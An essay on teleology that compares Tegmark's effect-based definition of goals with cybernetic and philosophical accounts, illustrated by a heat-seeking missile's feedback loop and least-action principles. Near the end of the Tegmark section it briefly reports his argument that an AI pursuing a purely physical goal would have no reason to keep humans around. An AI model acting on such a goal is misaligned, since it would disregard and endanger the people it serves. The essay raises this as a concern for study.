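# Whether physical systems have goals, and what follows for artificial agents

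## The claim that nature has goals

When someone pours cold milk into hot coffee, the milk spreads until the mixture is uniform and lukewarm. A heat-seeking missile follows each turn of the aircraft ahead until it hits the aircraft or loses it. Both processes tend toward an end state that an onlooker can predict. Explaining a thing by such an end, rather than by its prior causes, is called teleology, and philosophers have argued since Aristotle about when it is legitimate. Most people would probably say that the missile has a goal and the milk doesn't, but it is harder to say what the difference is.

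The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) groups the two cases together in *Life 3.0*, a book on the future of artificial intelligence. He traces goal-oriented behaviour back to the laws of physics, calls rising disorder nature's apparent goal, and holds that a missile has a goal in a plain sense that requires no mind. He comes to the subject through AI, and would sum up the field's thorniest controversies in one word, "goals". These controversies include whose goals a machine should have and whether it would keep them as it became more intelligent.

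### What Tegmark means by a goal

Tegmark defines goal-oriented behaviour as "behavior more easily explained via its effect than via its cause", and having a goal as showing such behaviour. He gives these definitions to avoid confusion, without claiming that they are better than other people's. He prefers broad terms that fit machines as well as humans.

His example is a football player kicking the winning shot. Newton's laws explain the ball's flight most simply, as a reaction to the kick, so he concludes that the ball has no goal. He concludes that the player does have one, because "she wants to maximise her team's score" is short and predicts a good deal, whereas an account of her in terms of atoms pushing each other around would be impractically long.

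Under this test, a system can have goals without consciousness or feelings. Tegmark says that mousetraps, dishwashers and clocks have goals. So does the missile, because he thinks the simplest way to explain its behaviour is as a goal to hit a target. He remarks that a person being chased by a missile would hardly be comforted by the thought that machines can't have goals. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark co-founded, has the same passage almost word for word, and both versions use the phrase "in the narrow sense" of goals. He suggests that readers who still dislike the word "goal" can read "purpose" instead.

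The test is also comparative, and what counts as "more easily" depends on what the explainer already knows. Anyone who has looked at a mousetrap can explain it by its spring and latch at least as easily as by its goal of catching mice, so the mousetrap may not pass. A missile's circuits are less familiar, so most people can explain its behavior more easily by its target.

### Entropy and the second law

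Tegmark's argument relies on entropy, which is defined in terms of macrostates. A macrostate is a coarse description of a system that many detailed arrangements can satisfy. The temperature of a cup of coffee is a macrostate, since it does not specify where each molecule is or how fast it moves. For ten coins on a tray, 252 arrangements of heads and tails satisfy the macrostate "five heads", but only one satisfies "ten heads".

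Entropy is the logarithm of that number. For five heads it is ln 252, or about 5.5, and for ten heads it is ln 1, which is zero. More generally, entropy measures how much uncertainty a description leaves. Edge's *The Computational Universe* gives the example of an inchworm, which contains roughly Avogadro's number of atoms (about 6 × 10²³), so describing how every atom is jiggling would take roughly that many bits. Tegmark describes entropy as a measure of how messy things are.

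The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise until it reaches its maximum. If someone places ten coins heads up on a tray and shakes it thoroughly, the tray will usually show about five heads, because far more arrangements have about five heads than ten. All ten will land heads up about once in 1,024 shakes. Nothing pulls any single coin towards the even mixture. The law allows entropy to fall in one place if it rises by more elsewhere, so a refrigerator can cool its contents while warming the kitchen. Physicists still dispute the basis of the law. Stephen Wolfram writes in *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that it almost looks provable, but that a proof always seems to need something extra.

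### The argument in six premises

Tegmark tells his story as a history of the universe. As a list of premises it runs as follows.

1. Physicists can write all the laws of classical physics as optimisation. A light ray that enters water bends so as to minimise its travel time, much as a lifeguard runs further along the beach before she swims. Tegmark infers that goal-oriented behaviour was "hardwired in from the start".
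2. Entropy tends to a maximum. The end point is heat death, a state of perfect uniformity in which nothing changes any more, and the coffee reaches a small heat death of its own. (Tegmark sets gravity aside here, because gravity gathers matter into stars and galaxies.)
3. Matter with an outside supply of energy organises itself to dissipate that energy, which usually means turning useful energy into heat. Tegmark takes this from work on "dissipation-driven adaptation" by his MIT colleague Jeremy England and others. Molecules in sunlight, for example, would over time arrange themselves to absorb it better.
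4. Replication serves dissipation, since a structure that copies itself produces more absorbers of energy. Sugar on a kitchen floor can keep its chemical energy for years, but if ants find it they use the energy up in no time. Tegmark therefore calls replication an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps to accomplish a more fundamental one.
5. Brains serve replication. Evolution equipped animals with rules of thumb, such as eating when hungry and avoiding what hurts, and humans experience these rules as feelings. The rules are only approximate, and people can defy the goal behind them, as they do when they use contraceptives.
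6. Machines inherit or receive their goals from the people who build them. Organisms all began with replication, whereas a designer can give a machine almost any goal. Stoves heat food and refrigerators cool it, and some chess programs compete in tournaments to lose.

Tegmark concludes from this that matter needs no extra ingredient to have goals, and that the universe "keeps getting more teleological" as living things rearrange more of it for their own ends. His table of goal-oriented entities lists 100 billion tons of concrete and 20 billion tons of steel, compared with 400 billion tons of plants and 0.4 billion tons of human beings. He expects engineered matter to outweigh living matter soon.

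The premises are of very different kinds. The optimising form of classical laws is a mathematical fact, and the second law is a fundamental principle of physics. England's work is recent, and Tegmark's summary of it is sweeping. The claims that replication "serves" dissipation and that brains "serve" replication are partly interpretation. Ants do speed up the dissipation of the energy in sugar, but it takes a further argument to show that this effect is their purpose.

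The premise about optimisation is also in some tension with Tegmark's own definition of a goal. He describes the causal and optimising forms of a law as mathematically equivalent, and says introductory courses usually leave out the optimising form because its mathematics is harder. But on his definition, behaviour is goal-oriented only if its effect explains it *more easily* than its cause does. Much of classical physics, including the flight of the football, would then fail the test even though an optimisation principle covers it. The coffee passes, because predicting that it will end up uniform and lukewarm is far easier than following its molecules. The definition therefore seems to give the milk a goal but not the ball, which some readers will accept and others will take as a reason to doubt the test.

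Tegmark's wording allows both reactions. He often hedges, calling nature's goal "apparent" and saying that particles behaved "as though" they were trying to increase messiness. Elsewhere he writes of goals built into the laws of physics. The hedged version is hard to reject and commits him to little, but it does not establish that the laws contain goals.

### Utility functions and policies

Economists and AI researchers also describe agents in terms of optimisation, and they distinguish between utility functions and policies, which the word "goal" tends to conflate. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter might give 10 to arriving on time, 4 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving at all. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The commuter's policy might be to take the bus nine times out of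 ten when it rains and to cycle whenever it is dry. An observer can watch the commuter follow this policy but has to infer the utility function.

Tegmark considers a utility function for the whole universe. It would assign a "goodness" value to every possible arrangement of the universe's particles, of which there are more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeroes), and he calls this a computational nightmare. Entropy is a much simpler function of the same general form, since it assigns a number to every macrostate. Mathematically, entropy could therefore serve as the utility function of a cup of coffee, but it is less clear what the coffee's policy would be or what would count as one of its actions.

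### Older words for ends in nature

Aristotle held that a full explanation of anything should include its purpose, or final cause (*telos*). Wolfram Science's *Teleology* notes that for natural systems he often meant just the final form that the system reaches. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr traced the idea to the orderly development of an egg into an adult, and observed that people had since applied "teleological" to many things that do not necessarily seek goals (essay reproduced in part on the mailing list Darwin-L, 1993). Aristotle did not suppose that a designer had given natural things their purposes. An essay in Berfrois compares his view of these purposes to the modern view of gravity as an impersonal aspect of matter.

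Physics moved away from this picture after Avicenna, Galileo and others suggested that objects left to themselves keep moving. Discover's *Dysteleological Physicalism* states that, at a basic level, objects only obey rules that take them from their present state to the next one, and that the goal-driven view of the world is "unsupported by science". Tegmark accepts the same physics but disagrees about what people can justifiably say given that its laws can be written as optimisation.

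Biologists had a more practical difficulty, because they could hardly describe animals without mentioning ends. Some were so wary of this that they would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe the direction of a behaviour without treating its end as its cause. Pittendrigh claimed to have invented the word, but Boris Hennig points out that the adjective had been used in a very similar way some twenty years earlier.

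Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" and narrowed it to systems that run on a programme of coded information. His example in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974) is the wood thrush. Writing that the bird migrates in autumn "in order to escape" the winter implies that a programme governs the migration, while writing that it migrates "and thereby escapes" the winter leaves that information out. Mayr used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end state through physical law alone. A falling stone and milk spreading through coffee are teleomatic in this sense. A homing device is teleonomic, at least if its built-in guidance counts as a programme.

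Mayr thus sorts processes by how they work, and Tegmark by how people can most easily explain them, so they can classify the coffee differently. They also disagree about evolution. Tegmark calls replication evolution's one fundamental goal, while Mayr found no evidence that evolutionary lines seek goals and reserved the term "teleonomic" for the behaviour of the organisms that evolution produces. On Mayr's terms, Tegmark's chain begins with teleomatic processes and ends with teleonomic ones, so it needs an account of how physical law gave rise to programmes, which calling both ends "goal-oriented" does not provide.

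### Three questions about an end state

Much of the dispute is easier to follow when split into three questions: whether the system tends towards an end state, whether it is informative to call that state the system's goal, and whether anyone has a reason to promote that state.

The coffee does tend towards an end state, but saying "its goal is to be uniform" probably adds nothing to "it mixes until it is uniform". Nor does the second law give anyone a reason to stir it. A missile tends to reach its target, within the limits of its fuel and sensors, because it uses feedback to correct its course. Talk of its goal is useful to a pilot who knows nothing about its circuits. The people who fired the missile have a reason to want it to hit, and the pilot has a strong reason to prevent that.

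In *Will AI Create a New Form of Life?*, John Richer (2021) accuses Tegmark of inferring a goal from the existence of an end state. His example is a swift that darts about catching insects until someone shoots it and it falls to the ground. One can describe the fall economically by its direction and end point, but Richer argues that only the hunting was goal-directed. He locates an animal's goal in the animal, which corrects its own deviations from the path, and the "goal" of thermodynamics in the mind of the scientist who describes it.

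The example of the swift shows that reaching a describable end is not enough for having a goal. Tegmark can partly answer this, because gravity explains the fall at least as easily as the end point does, so the dead bird fails his test just as the football does. But Richer's objection still stands for the coffee, because there the end state is the easier way to predict what happens.

Tegmark is more careful about whether anyone should promote nature's supposed goals than his language about cosmic drives might suggest. He admits he found the prospect of heat death depressing when he first learned of it. He also thinks people who understand their genes' goal of replication find it rather banal and easy to ignore, and he does not tell them to have more children.

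The question matters more when someone has to choose a goal for a machine. In the book excerpts at sive.rs, Tegmark says that, of the goals anyone can currently program, only those stated purely in physical quantities such as energy and entropy are sure to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. He adds that humans are not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem. An AI that pursued a purely physical goal to the end would therefore have no particular reason to keep people around.

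## How a heat-seeking missile reaches its target

A heat-seeking missile carries an instrument that measures how far off course it is, and uses the measurement to steer. When milk spreads through coffee, nothing in the cup measures how much mixing remains. People often give this difference as the reason for saying that the missile has a goal and the coffee doesn't. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether the reason is good enough.

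### The control loop

A simple heat-seeking missile has a seeker in its nose, which is an infrared detector on a swiveling mount. An aircraft's engine and exhaust are much hotter than the sky behind them, so the detector registers them as a bright spot. The missile repeats the following cycle many times a second.

1. *Sensor.* The seeker registers how far the hot spot lies from the centre of its field of view.
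2. *Error signal.* Motors swivel the seeker to bring the spot back to the centre. The rate at which they have to turn it equals the rate at which the line of sight, the imaginary line from missile to aircraft, is rotating.
3. *Correction.* The fins move so that the missile accelerates sideways, in the direction in which the line of sight is rotating.
4. *New error.* The missile is now on a slightly different course, so the line of sight rotates at a different rate, and the cycle starts again from there.

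Sailors know that if another ship keeps getting closer while its bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide. A missile therefore puts itself on a collision course by stopping its line of sight to the target from rotating while the distance shrinks.

The standard textbook rule sets the missile's sideways acceleration equal to a constant times the closing speed times the rotation rate of the line of sight. With a constant of 4, a closing speed of 600 m/s and a rotation rate of 0.01 radians per second (a little over half a degree), the missile accelerates sideways at 4 × 600 × 0.01 = 24 m/s², about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity.

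Suppose the aircraft is 6,000 metres away and keeps flying straight, so the missile has ten seconds to go. If the missile did not steer at all, it would miss by 600 metres. If it steers by the rule and its fins respond instantly, then after five seconds the rotation rate has fallen to 0.0025 radians per second and the correction to 6 m/s². If the steering failed then, the missile would miss by about 38 metres. If it failed after eight seconds, the missile would miss by less than one metre.

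If the aircraft turns, the line of sight starts to rotate again and the missile turns too, without predicting what the pilot will do. A missile whose frame can withstand an acceleration of 300 m/s² can follow the rule at this closing speed only while the line of sight rotates at 0.125 radians per second or less. A pilot who turns hard at the last moment may make it rotate faster than that.

Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback because a measured error causes an action that reduces the error. Each cause in the loop comes before its effect. The heat that reaches the seeker moves the fins a moment later, and the future collision has no effect on them.

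### Purpose as feedback

The classic attempt to define purpose by feedback, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), came out of the same kind of engineering. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would extrapolate an aircraft's track to forecast where it would be when a shell arrived. The paper proposed to classify behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out of it, leaving aside how the object works inside.

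They define behaviour as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that someone could detect from outside. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. They define a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

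Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the behaviour along the way. A snake striking at a frog uses no feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to adjust. Behaviour that uses feedback may also be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

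"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a purposeful machine, and a heat-seeking missile is another. The paper classes a cat's pursuit of a mouse as predictive because the cat runs towards where the mouse will be. An observer would have to class the missile's behaviour as predictive too, because it flies towards a point ahead of the aircraft. But the missile's circuits make no prediction. They steer it to keep its line of sight to the aircraft from rotating, which is enough to bring it to that point without calculating where the point is.

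This definition is stricter than Tegmark's. He says clocks have goals, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude them because a clock's movement, though orderly, works towards no final condition. They also exclude guns, because someone can fire a gun at random. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error. They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect.

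The essay states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but its classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the essay uses "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the goal has to set off any purposeful act, but it continues to correct the act only in teleological behaviour. On that reading, a mousetrap, which the mouse sets off, is probably purposeful but not teleological.

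Comparing machines with animals produced a testable idea. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots. It then corrects more strongly the other way, overshoots further, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, make similar swings when they lift a glass of water, and spill it. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

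### Taylor's objection and the reply

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the essay "highly original and provocative" but attacked nearly all of its definitions as far too broad. For instance, a perfectly still object with other things moving around it would count as behaving, because its relation to its surroundings changes.

The 1943 essay gave the roulette wheel and the clock as examples of machines without purposeful behaviour. Taylor, as Nahas reports, pointed out that someone could add a weight to the wheel so that it tended to stop at one number, or that the clock might happen to break down at midnight on 1 January. Each machine would then reach a definite final condition, and so would suddenly have a purpose.

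Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in their paper. Nahas notes that they conceded the point about the weighted roulette wheel. They revised their classification to allow passive things to be purposeful too, and gave the wheel and the compass needle as examples.

They still held, as a matter of method, that an observer has to be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a set of sensors and controls was driving it. They also considered a weapon that turns out to hunt innocent people,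 which its designer did not intend.

The car example is convincing up to a point. The man on the road can predict the car equally well in both cases and should jump the same way. But the concession about passive things weakened the reply. It could have dismissed the broken clock, because nothing in a clock measures its distance from midnight or acts to reduce it. The compass needle is harder to dismiss, since it swings back to north whenever someone pushes it away. If that is enough to count as having a purpose, then a great many lifeless things have purposes.

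Taylor then proposed his own definition, in which purposeful behaviour results from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. This excludes the compass, but it also excludes the missile, unless we interpret "desire" and "belief" very broadly. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, later observed that both sides had accepted the notion of feedback largely on intuition. They had no agreed way to decide whether a compass needle uses feedback.

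### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers tried to specify the pattern of behaviour more exactly. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a match between a system's response and its circumstances that would bring about the same outcome across a range of possible circumstances, not just the actual ones. When an aircraft turns left, the missile behind it turns left. Sommerhoff's account depends on the missile also turning right if the aircraft had turned right.

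The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Two terms from this tradition are still used, and *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines them as follows.

- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, when something disturbs it within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

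A disturbance here is something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. His main example is a falcon, which can find its way to prey from almost anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey runs or a tree is in the way. A missile does the same within its limits. It can start from behind the target aircraft or from the side, and if a gust pushes it off course, its line of sight to the target rotates and it steers back in response.

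Both definitions avoid words like "goal" and "purpose" because these philosophers wanted to explain goal-directedness in terms of causes alone. They also leave out designers' intentions, since explaining the missile's goal by what its designers intended would only explain one purpose by another. Tugby explains that, on this view, a system that came about by accident could be goal-directed if it had the right organisation.

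The biologist Daniel McShea later argued that persistent and plastic systems are physically alike in that each sits inside a larger field that directs it. A hot engine radiates in many directions, so its radiation reaches a large region of sky, and at each point there it arrives from the direction of the engine. A missile that a gust has knocked sideways is still inside that region, so it can still find its way. Persistence and plasticity tend to occur together because the field covers both the places where the missile might start and the places where a disturbance might put it. On this account, much of what directs the missile is outside it, so the goal need not be somewhere in the electronics.

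### A marble, a pendulum, a thermostat and a bacterium

The trouble is that very simple things pass both tests. If someone places a marble anywhere on the inside of a bowl, it will roll about and come to rest at the bottom, so it is plastic. If someone flicks it, it comes back, so it seems to be persistent. McShea's account doesn't obviously exclude it either, because gravity and the shape of the bowl together direct the marble from every side. A pendulum does the same, provided that there is some friction. (Without friction it would swing through its lowest point for ever and would never settle there.)

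A thermostat passes the tests too, but it works more like the missile. The idea dates back to at least 1624, when a letter quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose* credited the inventor Cornelis Drebbel with a furnace that would keep a fire at any desired heat. In a common household version, a strip of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch when the room falls to, say, 19.5 °C. The heater warms the room, the strip straightens, and the switch opens at 20.5 °C. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster and the heater runs for longer.

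Persistence is always limited to some range of conditions. Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and has a 3,000-watt heater with the thermostat set to 20 °C. At 5 °C outside, the house loses 1,500 watts, so the heater runs half the time. At −5 °C, it runs five-sixths of the time. At −15 °C, the house would need 3,500 watts to stay at 20 °C, which is more than the heater can supply, so the heater runs constantly and the house settles at 15 °C.

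The bacterium *E. coli* swims in roughly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of a nutrient now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it. Many runs go the wrong way, but on average the bacterium moves toward the food. It does so from any side of the food, and again after a current has swept it away, so it is plastic and persistent in a statistical sense.

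Few people would put the marble in the same class as the bacterium, so Nagel added a condition. In a goal-directed system, the variables describing the disturbance and the correction must be independent, meaning that the laws of physics alone would let each take any value, within limits, whatever the other's value at that moment. The system's organisation then makes them match.

The marble does not meet this condition. For small displacements, the force that pushes it back is its weight times its distance from the bottom divided by the radius of the bowl. In a bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres, the sideways push is always a tenth of the marble's weight at 1 centimetre from the bottom and two-tenths at 2 centimetres. Nobody can displace the marble without producing the correction, because the displacement and the correction are two aspects of one fact. The pendulum and the compass needle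 fail for the same reason.

The missile passes this test because a given rotation of the line of sight is physically compatible with any position of the fins. If a wire breaks, for example, the line of sight will rotate while the fins stay still. Similarly, a room can be cold while its heater is off because a fuse has blown. Some mutant bacteria swim well but cannot tumble, so they go straight on regardless of changes in the food around them.

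Independence of this kind is a real difference between the two systems, since a missile's steering can develop a fault, while a marble has no internal mechanism that could fail. But whether a system meets the condition depends on what is held fixed. If the missile's wiring stays as it is, the rotation of the line of sight determines the movement of the fins about as strictly as the marble's position determines the force on it. If the bowl can be changed as freely as the wiring, the marble can also be displaced without being corrected, because on a flat plate no force brings it back. Nagel therefore needs a reason to treat the wiring as part of the organisation and the shape of the bowl as part of the background.

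The old distinction between active and passive behaviour is part of that reason. The marble returns to the bottom using the energy that the flick gave it. The missile turns using energy from its own motion and its own power supply, and the heat that reaches the seeker only controls how the missile uses that energy. The thermostat and the bacterium also draw on a separate supply. When a weak signal controls a separate source of energy, the link between error and correction can fail or vary on its own, and Nagel's condition seems to have been meant to pick out links of this kind. Rosenblueth and Wiener were therefore probably wrong to include passive things. Excluding them still leaves a somewhat blurred line, but it separates the missile from the marble and the milk in the coffee.

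### The missile that follows a flare

Pilots protect themselves from heat-seeking missiles by releasing flares, which burn hotter than the engine. The seeker of a simple missile turns towards the brighter source, and the missile chases the flare with the same persistence and plasticity that it showed towards the aircraft. People naturally say that the flare has fooled the missile, which assumes that the missile's goal was the aircraft. One could equally say that its goal was always the hottest thing in view and that it is now achieving that goal.

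A simple heat-seeking missile can be described as pursuing an aircraft or as pursuing the hottest thing in view. Both descriptions predict the same flight until someone releases a flare. The missile then flies toward the flare, so the second description is better on the behavioural definitions. The thermostat has the same weakness. If someone puts a candle under it, its metal strip stays warm while the room goes cold, because the thermostat regulates the temperature of the strip.

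The loop in the missile responds to the rotation of the line of sight, and that rotation can be zero without any collision. If an aircraft flies straight ahead of the missile at exactly the same speed, the line of sight doesn't rotate, the fins don't move, and the missile follows at a constant distance until its fuel runs out. So "keep the line of sight from rotating" predicts the steering here, while "hit the hot thing" would suggest that the missile would do something else.

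More recent seekers compare several infrared wavelengths or form an image, so they can distinguish many flares from aircraft. A missile with such a seeker follows fewer things that aren't aircraft, so "its goal is the aircraft" describes it more accurately. The description is still imperfect, since the missile would presumably follow a good enough decoy.

Calling the missile's chase after a flare a *mistake* requires a standard of success that its behaviour doesn't supply. The obvious source is the people who built and fired the missile, who wanted it to hit the aircraft. Their aim explains why the missile exists and why they would be disappointed if it followed a flare instead, but it doesn't help the pilot predict what the missile will follow.

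### The missile with no target

Suppose someone fires the missile into an empty sky. It flies straight on, with its seeker working normally but nothing to detect. The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object, and here there is no other object. Philosophers had already noticed this problem in people. According to Nahas, the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry wrote in 1918 of someone hunting for a pin. The person isn't responding to any particular pin, and can keep hunting even if there is no pin to find.

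Tugby treats this as part of a wider problem of failure. If observers can ascribe a goal only to something they have seen reach it, it is unclear what to say about something that rarely or never does, such as the machine that keeps overshooting its light. His main example comes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The crouching is consistent with the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse, but also with the hypothesis that it is after a bird.

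The usual response is to appeal to what would have happened if a target had been present. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, and if a hot engine had come into view, the missile would have turned towards it. This distinguishes a working missile from one with a dead battery, even though both fly the same path in an empty sky.

However, it has counterexamples as a full definition of having a goal. Tugby compares them to the ones philosophers have found for definitions of properties like fragility, and they are easy to adapt to the missile.

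- A safety device might switch off the seeker as soon as any engine came into view. The missile is steering by heat right up to that moment, but it is false that it would pursue an engine if one appeared. One can repair the definition by requiring that the inner workings stay the same for long enough.
- The repair doesn't help if the cause of failure is outside. If every aircraft released a flare immediately, the seeker would work perfectly and the missile would still never reach an aircraft.
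- Some conditionals are true but seem to name the wrong goal. Scheffler's cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it isn't crouching there for cream.

It is hard to fix the definition by adding "unless something gets in the way", because nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance. And if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition amounts to saying that the missile will reach its target unless it doesn't. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no such definition can work, but he takes these difficulties as a reason to explore the view that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems. On this view, the property explains why the conditionals are true, rather than consisting in them.

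A less drastic response is to look inside the missile. These puzzles are most serious for someone limited to observing behaviour, as the 1943 essay recommended. An engineer who opens the missile can see how the seeker connects to the fins and work out how the missile would respond to an engine, a flare or a safety switch, even in untested cases. Saying that a missile in an empty sky has a goal then means that it is in working order and would steer towards a suitable heat source in ordinary conditions. This leaves some borderline cases unclear, but it doesn't require a relation to an aircraft that isn't there. The cat remains harder to explain than the missile, because nobody can yet tell from a cat's brain whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird.

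The table applies the tests to the systems discussed above. "Independent correction" is Nagel's condition. The last column shows whether the energy for the correction comes from a supply separate from the disturbance.

| System | Plastic? | Persistent? | Independent correction? | Separate energy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock that breaks at midnight | No | No | No correction | No correction |
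| Compass needle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pendulum with friction | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat and heater | Yes | Yes, up to the heater's power | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium in a nutrient gradient | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Yes | Yes |
| Missile behind an aircraft | Yes, within range and view | Yes, up to its turning limit | Yes | Yes |
| Missile behind a flare | Yes, towards the flare | Yes, towards the flare | Yes | Yes |
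| Missile in an empty sky | Only if a target appeared | Only if a target appeared | Yes | Yes |

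## Least time and least action as goals of physical law

Tegmark finds the beginnings of goals in the laws that govern light, because physicists can write them as optimisation, even though nothing in a ray of light measures and corrects an error as a missile's seeker and fins do. He considers this form "more elegant and profound" than the equivalent causal one. Gottfried Leibniz made a similar claim in the seventeenth century, in a passage that appears in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010). He held that people can explain every fact either by efficient causes, which produce it, or by final causes, or purposes. His example was optics, where he thought final causes led to predictions that would otherwise be hard to find.

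### The lifeguard and the ray of light

Suppose Tegmark's lifeguard stands 10 metres from the water's edge, and a swimmer in trouble is 10 metres out and 20 metres along the beach. She runs at 7 m/s and swims at 1.5 m/s. A straight line would take her 11.4 seconds, more than nine of them in the water. If she enters the water 18.1 metres along the beach, she covers a greater distance but arrives in 9.7 seconds. Entering at 20 metres and swimming straight out takes slightly longer, 9.9 seconds.

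To find the best entry point, imagine moving it 10 centimetres further along. Starting from the straight line, this adds about 0.01 seconds of running and saves about 0.05 seconds of swimming, so it is worth doing. At the best point, the extra running exactly cancels the saving. The University of Virginia's *Fermat’s Principle of Least Time* considers a similar small shift for light entering glass. If α and β are the angles that her running and swimming paths make with a line straight out to sea, the condition is

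sin α / 7 = sin β / 1.5.

Her best route has α = 61.1° and β = 10.8°. The ratio of the sines is about 4.67, which is 7 divided by 1.5.

This is the law of refraction (Snell's law), with her speeds in place of the speeds of light. Light travels about 1.33 times as fast in air as in water, so a ray that enters the water at 60° to the vertical continues at about 40.5°. According to the philosopher Glick in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, Pierre de Fermat demonstrated in 1662 that light takes the path of least time.

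Glick also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wondered how light finds this path and whether it smells the nearby ones. Christiaan Huygens had proposed a mechanism in 1678, in which every point that a wave of light reaches becomes a source of new waves, which add up to the next wavefront. When a wavefront enters water at a slant, the part that enters first slows down first, so the whole front turns. This process produces the path of least time, although nothing in it depends on where the light will end up.

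### From least time to stationary action

A related principle covers moving bodies. Take any path that a body might follow between two places in a fixed time. At each moment, subtract its potential energy (energy of position) from its kinetic energy (energy of motion), and add up the results over the whole journey. Physicists call the total the action:

S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt.

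According to the principle of least action, the path that the body really follows has a smaller action than the alternatives.

For example, suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. If gravity is 10 m/s², the ball rises 5 metres and its action is −33.3 joule-seconds. A flight of the same general shape and duration that peaked at 4 or 6 metres would have an action of −32, and a ball that stayed in the hand would have an action of zero. In *A special lecture*, Feynman explains why the real flight has the lowest action as a balance between two effects. A ball that rises higher gains more potential energy, which lowers the action, but it has to move faster to do so in the same time, and the extra kinetic energy raises the action.

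Close to the real path, the action hardly changes. Moving the peak by 1 metre changes it by 1.33, but moving the peak by 10 centimetres changes it by only 0.013, a hundredth as much. Feynman uses this flatness to derive Newton's law. Call the real path x(t) and add a small deviation η(t), which is zero at the start and the end. The part of the change in action that is proportional to η must be zero, because otherwise either η or −η would lower the action. With m for the mass, V for the potential energy and V′ for its slope, this gives

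δS = ∫ [m (dx/dt)(dη/dt) − V′(x) η] dt = 0.

Integrating by parts moves the derivative from η to x. The terms at the two ends vanish because η is zero there, which leaves

δS = ∫ [−m d²x/dt² − V′(x)] η dt = 0.

This must hold for every η, including one that is zero except for a brief blip around any chosen moment. The bracket must therefore be zero at every moment, so mass times acceleration equals −V′(x). Since −V′(x) is the force, this is Newton's F = ma.

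Feynman also explains the result without calculus. If a whole path has the least action, so does every short piece of it, because otherwise changing that piece could lower the total. Over a very short piece, only the local slope of the potential energy matters, and that slope is the force. So the condition on the whole path reduces to a condition at each instant, and the ball doesn't have to respond to anything in its future.

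### What Maupertuis and Planck made of it

Pierre Maupertuis announced an early version of the principle of least action in 1744. He defined action as mass times speed times distance. *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman, 2023) recounts that he regarded this quantity as the "true expense of Nature" and believed that the Creator had given nature the goal of working as economically as possible. The mathematician Leonhard Euler, who had reached an equivalent principle independently, supported him for years.

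Maupertuis believed, wrongly, that light speeds up when it enters water. Under that assumption, least time predicts that the ray bends the wrong way, so he proposed that nature economises action instead, which gave the right bend. The observed bend therefore fits both least time with light slower in water and least action with light faster in water, which makes it weak evidence that nature economises anything.

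Veldman argues that Maupertuis's theory failed largely because of its mathematics. If action is like money, spending some should differ from spending none, but Euler found that the formula gave action no meaningful sign and perhaps no meaningful zero. A simple substitution also turns Maupertuis's action into a sum over time of *vis viva* (mass times speed squared), which Leibniz believed nature conserves. The critic Patrick d'Arcy asked whether nature was supposed to minimise the quantity or conserve it. Maupertuis also needed separate versions of the principle for collisions and levers, and these versions minimised different quantities.

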